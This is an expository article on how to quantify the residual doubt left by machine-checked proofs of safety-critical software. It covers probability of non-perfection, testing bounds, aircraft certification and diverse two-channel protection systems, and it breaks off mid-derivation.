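# Quantifying residual doubt in formally verified systems

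## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it leaves open

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine check, that a model of a system satisfies a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do or never do. Engineers use it when a failure could kill people or cost a great deal, as in aircraft controls, reactor protection and the innermost layers of operating systems, because a proof can cover every input the model allows, whereas a test tries only one. A system with an accepted proof can still fail, because the proof is about a mathematical model and the system is physical. Residual doubt is the probability, once a checker has accepted a proof, that the guarantee does not hold for the deployed system. Safety engineers have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether anyone can put a defensible number on it.

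In an invented example, gas enters a pressure vessel through a valve. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller reads the sensor ten times a second. The controller must shut the valve if the pressure goes above 8 bar. Its one-line program sets the command to "shut" if the reading is above 8. The program never sets the command back to "open"; only a person with a key can do that. The example is deliberately easy. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) name a program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold as one of the few kinds that can plausibly be claimed to be free of defects.

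### A proof about the valve

The specification might require that whenever the controller takes a reading while the pressure is above 8 bar, the valve must be closed half a second later and stay closed until a person resets it.

The model is a mathematical description of the program and its environment. The program part consists of a state (the latest reading and the current command) and a rule for how the state changes each cycle. The rest, called the environment model, consists of the formal assumptions that a proof makes about hardware, users, other software and the physical surroundings. Two assumptions are enough here: the reading equals the true pressure, and the valve closes within half a second of a "shut" command and stays closed while the command remains in effect.

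A proof is a chain of steps, each permitted by a fixed rule of logic, that leads from the model to the specification. As Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, a finite proof usually covers an endless variety of pressures by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. For the valve, the invariant is "if any reading so far was above 8, the command is 'shut'". At the start there are no readings, so the property holds. In each later cycle, the program sets the command to "shut" if the new reading is above 8 and otherwise leaves the command as it was. The property still holds in both cases, so by induction it holds after any number of cycles and for any history of pressures. Together with the two assumptions about the sensor and valve, this implies the specification.

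Machine-checked proofs about real programs run to many thousands of steps, and people build them with software called a proof assistant. Its kernel decides whether to accept a proof, and designers try to keep the kernel small. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the example of HOL Light, whose kernel is about 400 lines. The search for a proof may be long and clumsy, but only the kernel has to be correct for an accepted proof to be valid.

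### Three errors that survive

Suppose the programmer typed "below" where the program needed "above", so the controller shuts the valve at low pressure and leaves it open at high pressure. No valid proof can show that this program meets its specification. But the kernel that checks proofs is itself a program, and it may contain a soundness bug, a defect that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. Kang and Kim cite recent repairs of such bugs in the proof assistant Lean. A bad proof need not mean a bad controller, since the program may still be correct. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even when a proof is known to be wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

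Even if the checker is flawless, the specification can be wrong. If the engineer leaves out the words "and it remains closed", a program that reopens the valve as soon as the pressure drops to 7.9 bar still meets the specification. The pressure then stays near the vessel's limit while the valve repeatedly opens and shuts until it wears out. The specified pressure limit could also be wrong, because the vessel can hold only 6 bar when it is hot. In either case the theorem is true, but the property it proves is not the one the engineer needed.

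The last possibility is that the model does not match the world. For example, ice could block the pipe to the sensor, so that the reading stays at 5 bar while the pressure climbs to 12. Another program on the same processor could overwrite the command. A less visible mismatch is that the model might represent the reading as an ordinary number, while the controller stores it in tenths of a bar in one signed byte, where values above 12.7 bar wrap round to negative ones. If the pressure then jumps from below 8 to above 12.7 between two readings, the controller compares a negative number with 8 and leaves the valve open.

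Littlewood and Strigini regarded this mismatch as more fundamental than errors in proofs, which they expected better techniques to reduce. Other engineers compensate for a doubtful model with a crude but effective safety margin, such as making a pressure vessel strong enough for twice the expected pressure. Software has no obvious counterpart, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of some measurable stress. Its failures can also be abrupt. For example, a signed byte that stores pressure in tenths of a bar works correctly at 12.7 bar but overflows at 12.8.

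There is no sharp line between a bad specification and a bad model. If someone copies the sensor's nominal range, 0 to 8 bar, into the environment model, no modelled pressure ever exceeds 8 bar. The specification then holds trivially, and the checker will correctly accept a proof for a controller that does nothing. Rushby groups wrongly formalised requirements with wrongly formalised assumptions. Kang and Kim list four conditions on which an accepted proof depends: a sound checker, a consistent logical theory behind it, definitions that capture what people mean by safety, and a model that fits the deployed system. Their first two conditions both concern whether an accepted proof is a good one, so the lists differ mostly in how they divide the problem. All of them describe what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything unproved that must work correctly for the proof to apply to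 the deployed system. For the valve, this includes the kernel, the compiler, the processor, the sensor and the valve itself.

### Putting failure in terms of probability

Software does not age, but Rushby explains that it can still have a probability of failing because chance determines whether it meets the circumstances that activate a fault. When those circumstances occur, failure is certain. Suppose one pressure surge in 5,000 is abrupt enough to activate the one-byte fault. The controller's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly selected demand, here a surge that should shut the valve, so its pfd is 1/5,000. The same controller would have a smaller pfd at a plant with gentler surges. The pfd therefore depends on both the software and its operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands it meets in use. For a system that acts continuously,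 such as a flight control, engineers instead use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

A failure probability reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as which surge arrives next, and more study of the controller will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, such as whether the true probability is one in 5,000 or one in 500,000, or whether the fault exists at all. Evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is the only kind a proof can affect.

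The more demands or operating hours a system faces, the smaller its probability of failure must be. In Bertolino and Strigini's examples, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for thirty years, or 60 in all, has a 94% chance of never failing if its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³. A type of airliner with 400 aircraft in service makes 3.6 million flights over thirty years, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight leaves only about a 70% chance of no failure anywhere in the fleet. Rushby shows that aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from a similar calculation. A fleet flies about 10⁷ hours in its life, an aircraft may have a hundred potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, and regulators want none of them to occur.

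### How much testing a claim needs

Tests can exercise the real sensor, byte and valve, so they seem a natural remedy for all three errors, but they cannot cover every case. Kang and Kim stress that no finite list of passed tests can prove a statement about all inputs, and that the finite memory of real computers does not help in practice, because a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, far too many to check one by one. Testers can still seek a probability instead of certainty.

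Let p be the controller's pfd, and let the test demands be independent draws from the operational profile. The controller passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a controller this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, this gives n ≥ 3/p. After n demands without failure, the tester may therefore claim a pfd below 3/n at 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and the same steps give a minimum of 3/λ hours without failure.

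A Bayesian treats p as uncertain and updates a prior belief about it. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally credible beforehand, then after n successes the density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and its mean, which is also the probability that the next demand fails, is 1/(n + 2). This estimate reaches 10⁻⁴ after 9,998 successful demands, about a third of what the rule of three requires, but it gives less confidence because there is still a 37% chance that the true pfd is worse than 10⁻⁴. Reaching 95% certainty under the same prior takes almost exactly as many demands as the rule of three requires.

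| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| Failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 × 10⁹ hours (about 342,000 years) | 4.6 × 10⁹ hours (about 525,000 years) |

The test in the first row is practical for the valve. If one simulated surge takes a minute, 29,956 of them take about three weeks, and Rushby also puts the practical limit of this kind of testing at about 10⁻⁴. The test would almost certainly expose a fault that one surge in 5,000 triggers, but it would have a 94% chance of missing a fault that only one in 500,000 triggers.

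The calculations also depend on conditions that the tests cannot confirm. Ladkin (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, a message to a system safety mailing list, names two: future inputs must follow the same distribution as the tests, and the tester must detect every failure. A tester who judges the valve by a faulty specification will record failures as passes. The three weeks of surges would also be simulated, probably with a simulated sensor. If the sensor is simulated, the tests share the proof's weakest assumption, that the sensor never freezes.

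### The results of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether any refinement could make the figures in the second row of the table achievable. They took a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for one failure is 114,155 years with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

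They then tried the available ways around this problem. One was to extrapolate from the way a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. Using data from an earlier experiment, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁶ per input, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But the independence assumption is shaky. Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Measuring the rate of coincident failures directly runs into the original problem, because that rate must also be tiny.

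Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.32 years. They set such systems aside because they are not usually real-time systems, but the valve controller is close to this exception when its operation is counted in surges. For all other systems, they concluded that the requirement must either be relaxed until it is testable or be left unestablished by experiment. They also concluded that no experiment could show that formal verification produces more reliable software than voting versions do at these levels.

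Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by reasoning from prior beliefs. If no failure rate is favoured at the outset and a system then runs for t₀ hours without failure, its chance of surviving t more hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of prior failure-free operation. A good record in earlier projects is not enough to justify such a claim either. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the complement of the 1/(n + 2) formula, so ten successes out of ten still leave one chance in twelve of failure.

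Littlewood and Strigini agreed that nobody is so ignorant about carefully engineered software, and worked out what a better-informed engineer would have to believe. In one of their examples, an engineer who concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has a median life of a million hours must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the engineer's confidence comes from this prior belief rather than the test. They attributed the difficulty to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not fix. Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set one. They said the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests possible,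 but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones could be trusted.

If the confidence has to come from a belief held before testing, a proof is an obvious source, but current practice has no agreed way to convert this kind of evidence into a probability. Rushby gives the example of DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software, which set 57 assurance objectives at one level of criticality and 65 at the next. He reads the associated failure rates as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, and it is hard to see why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that one could in principle assign a failure probability to a proof, but doubted that anyone could do so easily or fit the result into a wider assessment. A proof covers every demand but gives no failure probability, while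 tests can support one only down to about 10⁻⁴. To combine them, an assessor needs a way to state how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it never fails in its stated environment however long it runs, and then an account of what the tests add.

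## Turning doubts about a proof into a probability of failure

In 2000 the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood proposed that the claim made for critical software should be perfection, and that an assessor should estimate the probability that this claim is true. Rushby applied the idea to formal verification in 2009. The central quantity is the probability of non-perfection (pnp), the chance that the software can fail at all in its stated environment.

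### Perfect with respect to what

A program is correct if it meets its written specification. It is perfect if it never fails, where a failure is any behaviour that breaks the safety claim, even if no one wrote down the relevant requirement. The controller that reopens the valve at 7.9 bar meets its incomplete specification but is not perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, count as faults only defects that could make the software violate a safety requirement in its context of use. A controller that stamps its log with the wrong date can therefore still be perfect. They accept that a subcontractor may prefer to define faults against the specification in its contract, right or wrong, but a probability defined that way excludes specification errors.

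Restricting the claim to safety also makes a high probability easier to believe. Bertolino and Strigini thought large commercial programs had a negligible chance of being free of defects. But they found a probability of perfection above 90% plausible when a formal proof excludes one behaviour, such as deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever). They thought the same of a program that can affect safety in only a few well-understood ways, if all of them have been rigorously checked.

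A series of tests yields a frequency of failure. A valid proof of the right property rules out the failure on every demand, but a flawed proof gives no indication of how often the software will fail. Doubt about a proof is therefore doubt about whether the software can fail, not about how often it would. Bertolino and Strigini observed that people who build or approve life-critical software already think this way, seeing an extra verification step as raising the chance that no dangerous defect remains, and seldom as lowering a bound on a failure rate.

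Strigini and Povyakalo point out another difference between the two measures. The pfd changes with the operational profile, whereas a probability of perfection still applies when the software is moved to any plant with the same range of demands and the same required responses.

A program is either perfect or not, so its probability of non-perfection (pnp) needs an interpretation. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem with comparable methods. The pnp is the fraction of those programs that are imperfect. In practice, an assessor cannot sample that population and has to state a degree of belief instead.

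### From imperfection to failure

Let q be the pfd of the software if it is imperfect. A randomly selected demand can lead to failure in two ways, and the law of total probability adds them:

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × (1 − pnp) + P(failure | imperfect) × pnp

The first term is zero, because perfect software does not fail. What remains is

pfd = pnp × q.

An assessor who knows nothing about q can set it to 1 and conclude that the pfd is at most pnp. This is very cautious for most software, but some systems have come close to q = 1. Bertolino and Strigini cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect certain to cause the loss of the mission, and the first delivered Space Shuttle software, which had a better than 1% chance of a synchronisation error when it started up. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane defect. Testing limits q, so it is valuable even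 to an assessor who relies mainly on a proof.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, shows how evidence that software is perfect can reduce the amount of testing needed. Early regulators of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that the software was faulty and asked for enough random testing to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. If they had accepted a 90% probability that the software was perfect, testing to 10⁻² would have supported the same pfd. By the rule of three, this would have reduced the requirement from about 3,000 failure-free demands to about 300.

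Multiplying two best guesses is safe only if the assessor's beliefs about pnp and q are independent. Suppose the assessor thinks the problem was equally likely to have been easy, with both numbers at 0.001, or hard, with both at 0.1. Each number then averages 0.0505, and the product of the averages is about 0.0026. The average of the products is 0.005, nearly twice as large, because the hard case raises both numbers. Rushby proposes either setting q to 1, which removes the problem, or reserving some probability for the case in which both numbers equal 1.

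### What an assessor should doubt

In 2009 Rushby reviewed the ways in which a formal verification can mislead an assessor. One is that the developers may have misunderstood the requirements or the environment. He regarded this as the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, yet he left it out of his calculation. He argued that verified software of this kind will usually be a small safety monitor that takes its requirements directly from the assurance case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system meets its safety claim. A mistake in those requirements would discredit the entire system, so he thought someone else should be responsible for it. That division of responsibility is sensible, but it does not make an accident less likely, and it fits poorly with his own definition of perfection, which includes a judgement that the requirements are the right ones.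 An assessor who wants the probability of an accident has to include this doubt.

Even when engineers understand the requirements, they may formalise them badly. If their axioms contradict each other, every statement becomes provable. They can rule this out by finding a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. Rushby worried most about axioms that are consistent but wrong. He advised engineers to test such axioms by trying to prove statements that should follow from them, and by checking that statements that should not follow have counterexamples.

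His next concern was gaps between what is proved and what runs. A team may prove an algorithm and then translate it into C by hand, or prove a property using exact square roots that the processor will round. He ranked an unsound prover last because, although all the major verification systems had contained flaws, he knew of no false theorem that had been used in a larger project.

Rushby wanted a pnp of about 10⁻⁴ for a verified channel that backs up a conventionally tested one. He thought an assessor could justify 10⁻⁴ for wrong formalisation, a similar figure for gaps and 10⁻⁵ for the prover. These figures sum to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly double his target. He based his ranking of the concerns on personal experience.

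### Adding the doubts

The sum needs no assumption that the errors are independent. The deployed system can be imperfect only if the proof is unsound, the specification is wrong or the model does not match the world. The probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, since adding them counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound:

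pnp ≤ P(proof error) + P(specification error) + P(model error)

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for organising assurance cases, contains a similar step, in which the assessor adds up the significance of the remaining doubts and uses the total in calculating confidence.

Suppose an assessor of the valve controller puts the three doubts at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻². The bound on pnp is 0.0201. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 0.019998, only slightly below the bound. If the specification and the model were always wrong together, the chance could be as low as 0.01. The true pnp may be lower still, because a program can be perfect even if its proof is invalid.

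Suppose also that the controller's pfd would be 10⁻³ if the guarantee were void. The bound on its overall pfd is then 0.0201 × 10⁻³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

| Change to the example | Bound on pnp | Bound on pfd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0201 | 2.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Proof doubt ten times smaller | 0.02001 | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Specification doubt ten times smaller | 0.0111 | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Specification and model doubts both ten times smaller | 0.0021 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
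| pfd if the guarantee is void ten times smaller | 0.0201 | 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ |

A tenfold improvement in the proof lowers the result by less than 0.5%. In this example, the developers would gain far more from reviewing the specification again, or from a few weeks of tests that bring q down to 10⁻⁴.

A single value of q ignores how much errors differ in their chance of causing failure. A specification with the wrong pressure limit might leave the vessel unprotected on nearly every surge, while a sensor pipe that ices up would matter only in hard frost. A more careful assessor gives each error its own q, multiplies it by the probability of that error, and adds the products. If a wrong specification meant failure on every demand, that error alone would contribute 10⁻², five hundred times the total above. Tests could remove most of that contribution, but only if the testers judge the results by what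 the vessel needs rather than by the same specification.

### Surviving a lifetime of demands

Few people care about one demand in isolation. The chance that the controller survives n independent demands without failure is

P(survive n) = (1 − pnp) + pnp × (1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the first does not depend on n. The probability of survival therefore never falls below the probability that the system is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini set out this result in 1998. If a system has a fixed pfd of p and no chance of being perfect, its probability of survival is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls towards zero for any p above zero. The next table compares the valve controller with a system that has the same chance of failing on its first demand, 2.01 × 10⁻⁵, but is certain to be faulty.

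| Demands | Probably perfect (pnp 0.0201, q 10⁻³) | Certainly faulty (pfd 2.01 × 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 13.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | about 2 in a billion |

The difference arises because the controller's 2 × 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. Either the controller will never fail, or it will fail about once in a thousand demands, and whichever is true applies to every demand. An engineer who treated the average as a failure rate and compounded it over a million demands would badly underestimate the chance of survival.

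Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a car model that sells a million units, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. If the system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure per trip, there is only a 5% chance that it never fails in any car over those 3 × 10⁹ trips. A 90% probability that the system is perfect is a much more modest claim, yet it gives at least a 90% chance of no failures.

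The floor covers design faults only. Engineers have to account separately for random failures, such as the valve sticking or the processor burning out. The floor also relies on a probability of exactly zero failures, which no record of past products can confirm. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow for software that is almost perfect, with a pfd very close to zero. The probability of survival then declines eventually, but if that pfd is small enough, the decline is negligible over the system's life.

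They also expected regulators and the public to reject a claim based on the floor alone. Avionics software with a 90% chance of perfection might, in the other 10% of cases, fail on one flight in a hundred, which makes the risk on the first flight one in a thousand. Evidence from tests or early operation has to exclude such cases. To combine that evidence with the floor, an assessor would normally need a full set of prior beliefs about q, which hardly anyone can justify. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the most pessimistic prediction comes from assuming that q has a single value, somewhere between 0 and 1. If q were close to 1, the first few runs would have revealed the fault, and if it were close to 0, the fault would rarely cause a failure.

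Under Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, a system with a 50% prior probability of perfection that has survived some number of demands has at least an 83% chance of surviving the same number again. With a 90% prior probability, the chance is at least 97%. A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero and invalidates the prediction. They regard this fragility as an advantage, because a manufacturer whose supposedly faultless product fails will normally withdraw it and look for the fault.

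### An explanation of aircraft certification

Rushby concluded in 2017 that no credible values of pnp and q multiply to give aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If certifiers assume that faulty software will fail, they need a pnp of 10⁻⁹, which nobody could defend. But regulators offer the number only as an aid to judgement. Their underlying requirement is that a fleet should be expected to survive its whole life without a catastrophic failure. A probability of perfection of about 90% might satisfy that.

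If ten aircraft types were certified on this basis, at least one would probably be faulty, so certifiers also need confidence that a faulty type would complete its flights without failure. Rushby interprets Strigini and Povyakalo's results to mean that the prediction stays well above the floor if more than a tenth of the total flights have already been completed without failure. At exactly a tenth, their formula gives a worst case of about 93%, which is only modestly above the 90% floor.

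An aircraft type may make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights in its life, while test flights might number a thousand. Rushby argues that certifiers can start by considering only the first few months of service. A thousand test flights can justify a total of 10,000, and sixty aircraft that each make 300 flights a year would fly the other 9,000 in six months. The record would then be ten times longer and could justify a larger fleet. Rushby calls this process bootstrapping.

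Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, presented the account as a hypothesis and suggested ways to test it. One was to ask certifiers how many of a hundred systems that had met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target. Another was to count systems in service that had never failed in this way. They considered both methods weak. The account matches what certifiers do, but this is limited support because the account was built to explain that practice.

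The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard case for this analysis. Rushby (2020) argues in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that the aircraft's flight-control software does not count against the analysis, because its development appears to have violated every principle of safety engineering. But passengers don't know whether the developers of an aircraft followed the process, so if pnp is to describe their risk, it has to include the chance that the developers did not. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) draw the same conclusion from the 737 MAX in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, and cite the aircraft as evidence that carefully reviewed safety claims are sometimes badly wrong.

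### Why a claimed 10⁻⁹ may carry no information

The formula for software is a special case of one that applies to any argument about risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument that it is improbable:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A). If a report puts this at 10⁻⁹, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, then P(X) is about 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. If the reported figure were 10⁻¹² instead, P(X) would be about 1.000 × 10⁻⁶. The reported figure barely affects the total because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. For software with an accepted proof, P(X | A) is zero, and the formula reduces to pnp × q.

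One in a thousand is not an especially harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, although the rate in physics or mathematics could be quite different.

"Probing the Improbable" says that a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. A machine-checked proof mainly guards against errors in the calculations. It would not have helped the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, who predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

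Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter on contact. They reasoned from the natural collisions of cosmic rays, which have not destroyed the stars, and bounded the risk at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each of the argument's roughly thirty steps has a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues say that this chance of a flaw overshadows the estimate, but the comparison also depends on how likely disaster is if the argument fails. The possibility of a flaw adds more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the risk only if that probability is above about 7 in 10 million.

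The argument turned out to be flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected bound was 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original. Experts can therefore miss a serious flaw in a high-stakes argument, and a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion.

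The larger collider at CERN raised the same worry about black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the collider's main safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues instead asked what one would have to believe to accept the risk. If society would tolerate a thousand expected deaths, and destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of destruction must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They stress that these numbers are illustrative and that there is very little basis for any estimate of the chance of disaster given a flaw.

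Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument could in general lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, but they point out that almost any alternative to a claimed probability of 10⁻⁹ is higher. They apply the same reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

Unlike the physicists, safety engineers can test how the system behaves if the main argument is wrong. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that a pfd is at most 10⁻⁹ and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most about 10⁻⁵, and a more ambitious claim than 10⁻⁹ would leave that bound almost unchanged. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) recommends separate "fall-back"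 arguments for modest levels of safety. If such an argument lowered the worst case from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the bound would fall to about 10⁻⁶, even if the main claim and the assessor's confidence in it stayed the same.

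## Two-channel systems in which one channel may be perfect

Engineers can install verified software beside a second, ordinary system, so that an accident requires both to fail. This arrangement is a physical counterpart to a fall-back argument. In *The use of proofs in diversity arguments* (2000), Littlewood considered a complex primary system with a backup so simple that it might be perfect. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby proved that the pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most the complex system's pfd times the simple system's probability of non-perfection (pnp).

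### A complex channel and a simple one

The work grew out of the difficulty of assessing reactor protection at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was correct, so the requirement was a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less. An assessor might well believe that it has no design faults, though not with certainty.

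Littlewood and Rushby call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Engineers call the arrangement "one-out-of-two" because one working channel is enough to bring the system to a safe state. For the pressure vessel, A might be a plant computer that monitors pressure, temperature and flow, and can shut off the gas among many other functions. B would be the formally verified one-line controller, with its own sensor and valve.

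The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds that the system needs a perfect means of telling when A has failed. A backup that waits for A to fail does need this, but the vessel's controller does not, because it monitors the pressure and shuts its valve regardless of what A does.

### Why two failure probabilities do not multiply

Two channels that each have a measured pfd of 10⁻³ have a pfd of 10⁻⁶ as a pair only if they fail independently. They generally do not, because demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. When channel A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so channel B is more likely to fail too.

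Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard. On a hard demand, a tenth of the programs that a competent team might write will fail, and on an easy demand none will. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard demands, so the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product. For two channels whose programmers worked separately, Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula as

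pfd of the pair = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the chances that programs written for each channel fail on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost the whole of the result. Measuring it directly in a real system takes about as much testing as measuring the pfd of the pair. The same difficulty arises when two proof checkers examine one proof.

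Some engineers multiply the two channels' claimed probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) even though the channels' failures may be dependent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe a safety argument that each channel was much better than its claimed pfd, so the product of the two claims had to be conservative. They object that nobody knows how to compare the caution in the two claims with the dependence between the failures. The stakes can be high, as with the claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ they cite for the combined safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor.

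### The proof

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking a different question about B, namely whether it can fail at all. Take pfd_A and pnp_B as known for now. On a random demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which gives four cases. The system cannot fail in the two cases where A succeeds, or in the case where A fails and B is perfect. Only one term remains:

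P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails, B imperfect) × P(A fails, B imperfect)

The next step is deliberately pessimistic. An imperfect B might still handle most of the demands that defeat A, but nobody knows how many, so the proof assumes that it handles none of them. The first factor becomes 1:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails, B imperfect)

Independence enters only now. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole program, and it does not change from one demand to the next. Once pfd_A is known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether this particular demand will defeat A. The joint probability therefore splits into a product:

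P(system fails) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this step with two urns. One holds every possible demand, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, with black balls for the imperfect ones. The colour of a ball drawn from the first urn does not affect the colour of a ball drawn from the second. Some demands are still hard, and an imperfect B may well fail on the same ones as A, but the pessimistic step has already allowed for the worst possible overlap.

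Because the theorem is pessimistic, its bound may not show the benefit of a second channel. In the earlier example, the valve controller had a pnp of 0.0201 and, if imperfect, a pfd of 10⁻³, so its own pfd was about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the controller as channel B, adding a channel A with a pfd of 10⁻³ gives a bound of 10⁻³ × 0.0201, which is the same number. The second channel almost certainly makes the vessel safer, but the bound is no lower than the pfd already supported by tests of B. The theorem is most useful when B has a good proof and little test evidence.

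The argument would not work if "B is perfect" were replaced with "B has a valid proof". B could fail despite a valid proof if the specification is wrong, so the case in which A fails and B has a valid proof would no longer contribute zero to the probability of system failure. An assessor uses a proof as evidence when estimating pnp_B.

### Errors that affect both channels

In practice the assessor does not know pfd_A or pnp_B and has only beliefs about them. The probability of failure is then at most the average of pfd_A × pnp_B over those beliefs. That average equals the product of the two separate averages if the beliefs are independent, but they may not be. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may doubt whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose some confidence in B as well.

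Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such dependence is a possible error at a level above both channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared mechanism. They propose to set aside a probability C for all errors of this kind and to assume that, if there is one, A fails on every demand and B is imperfect. The bound becomes

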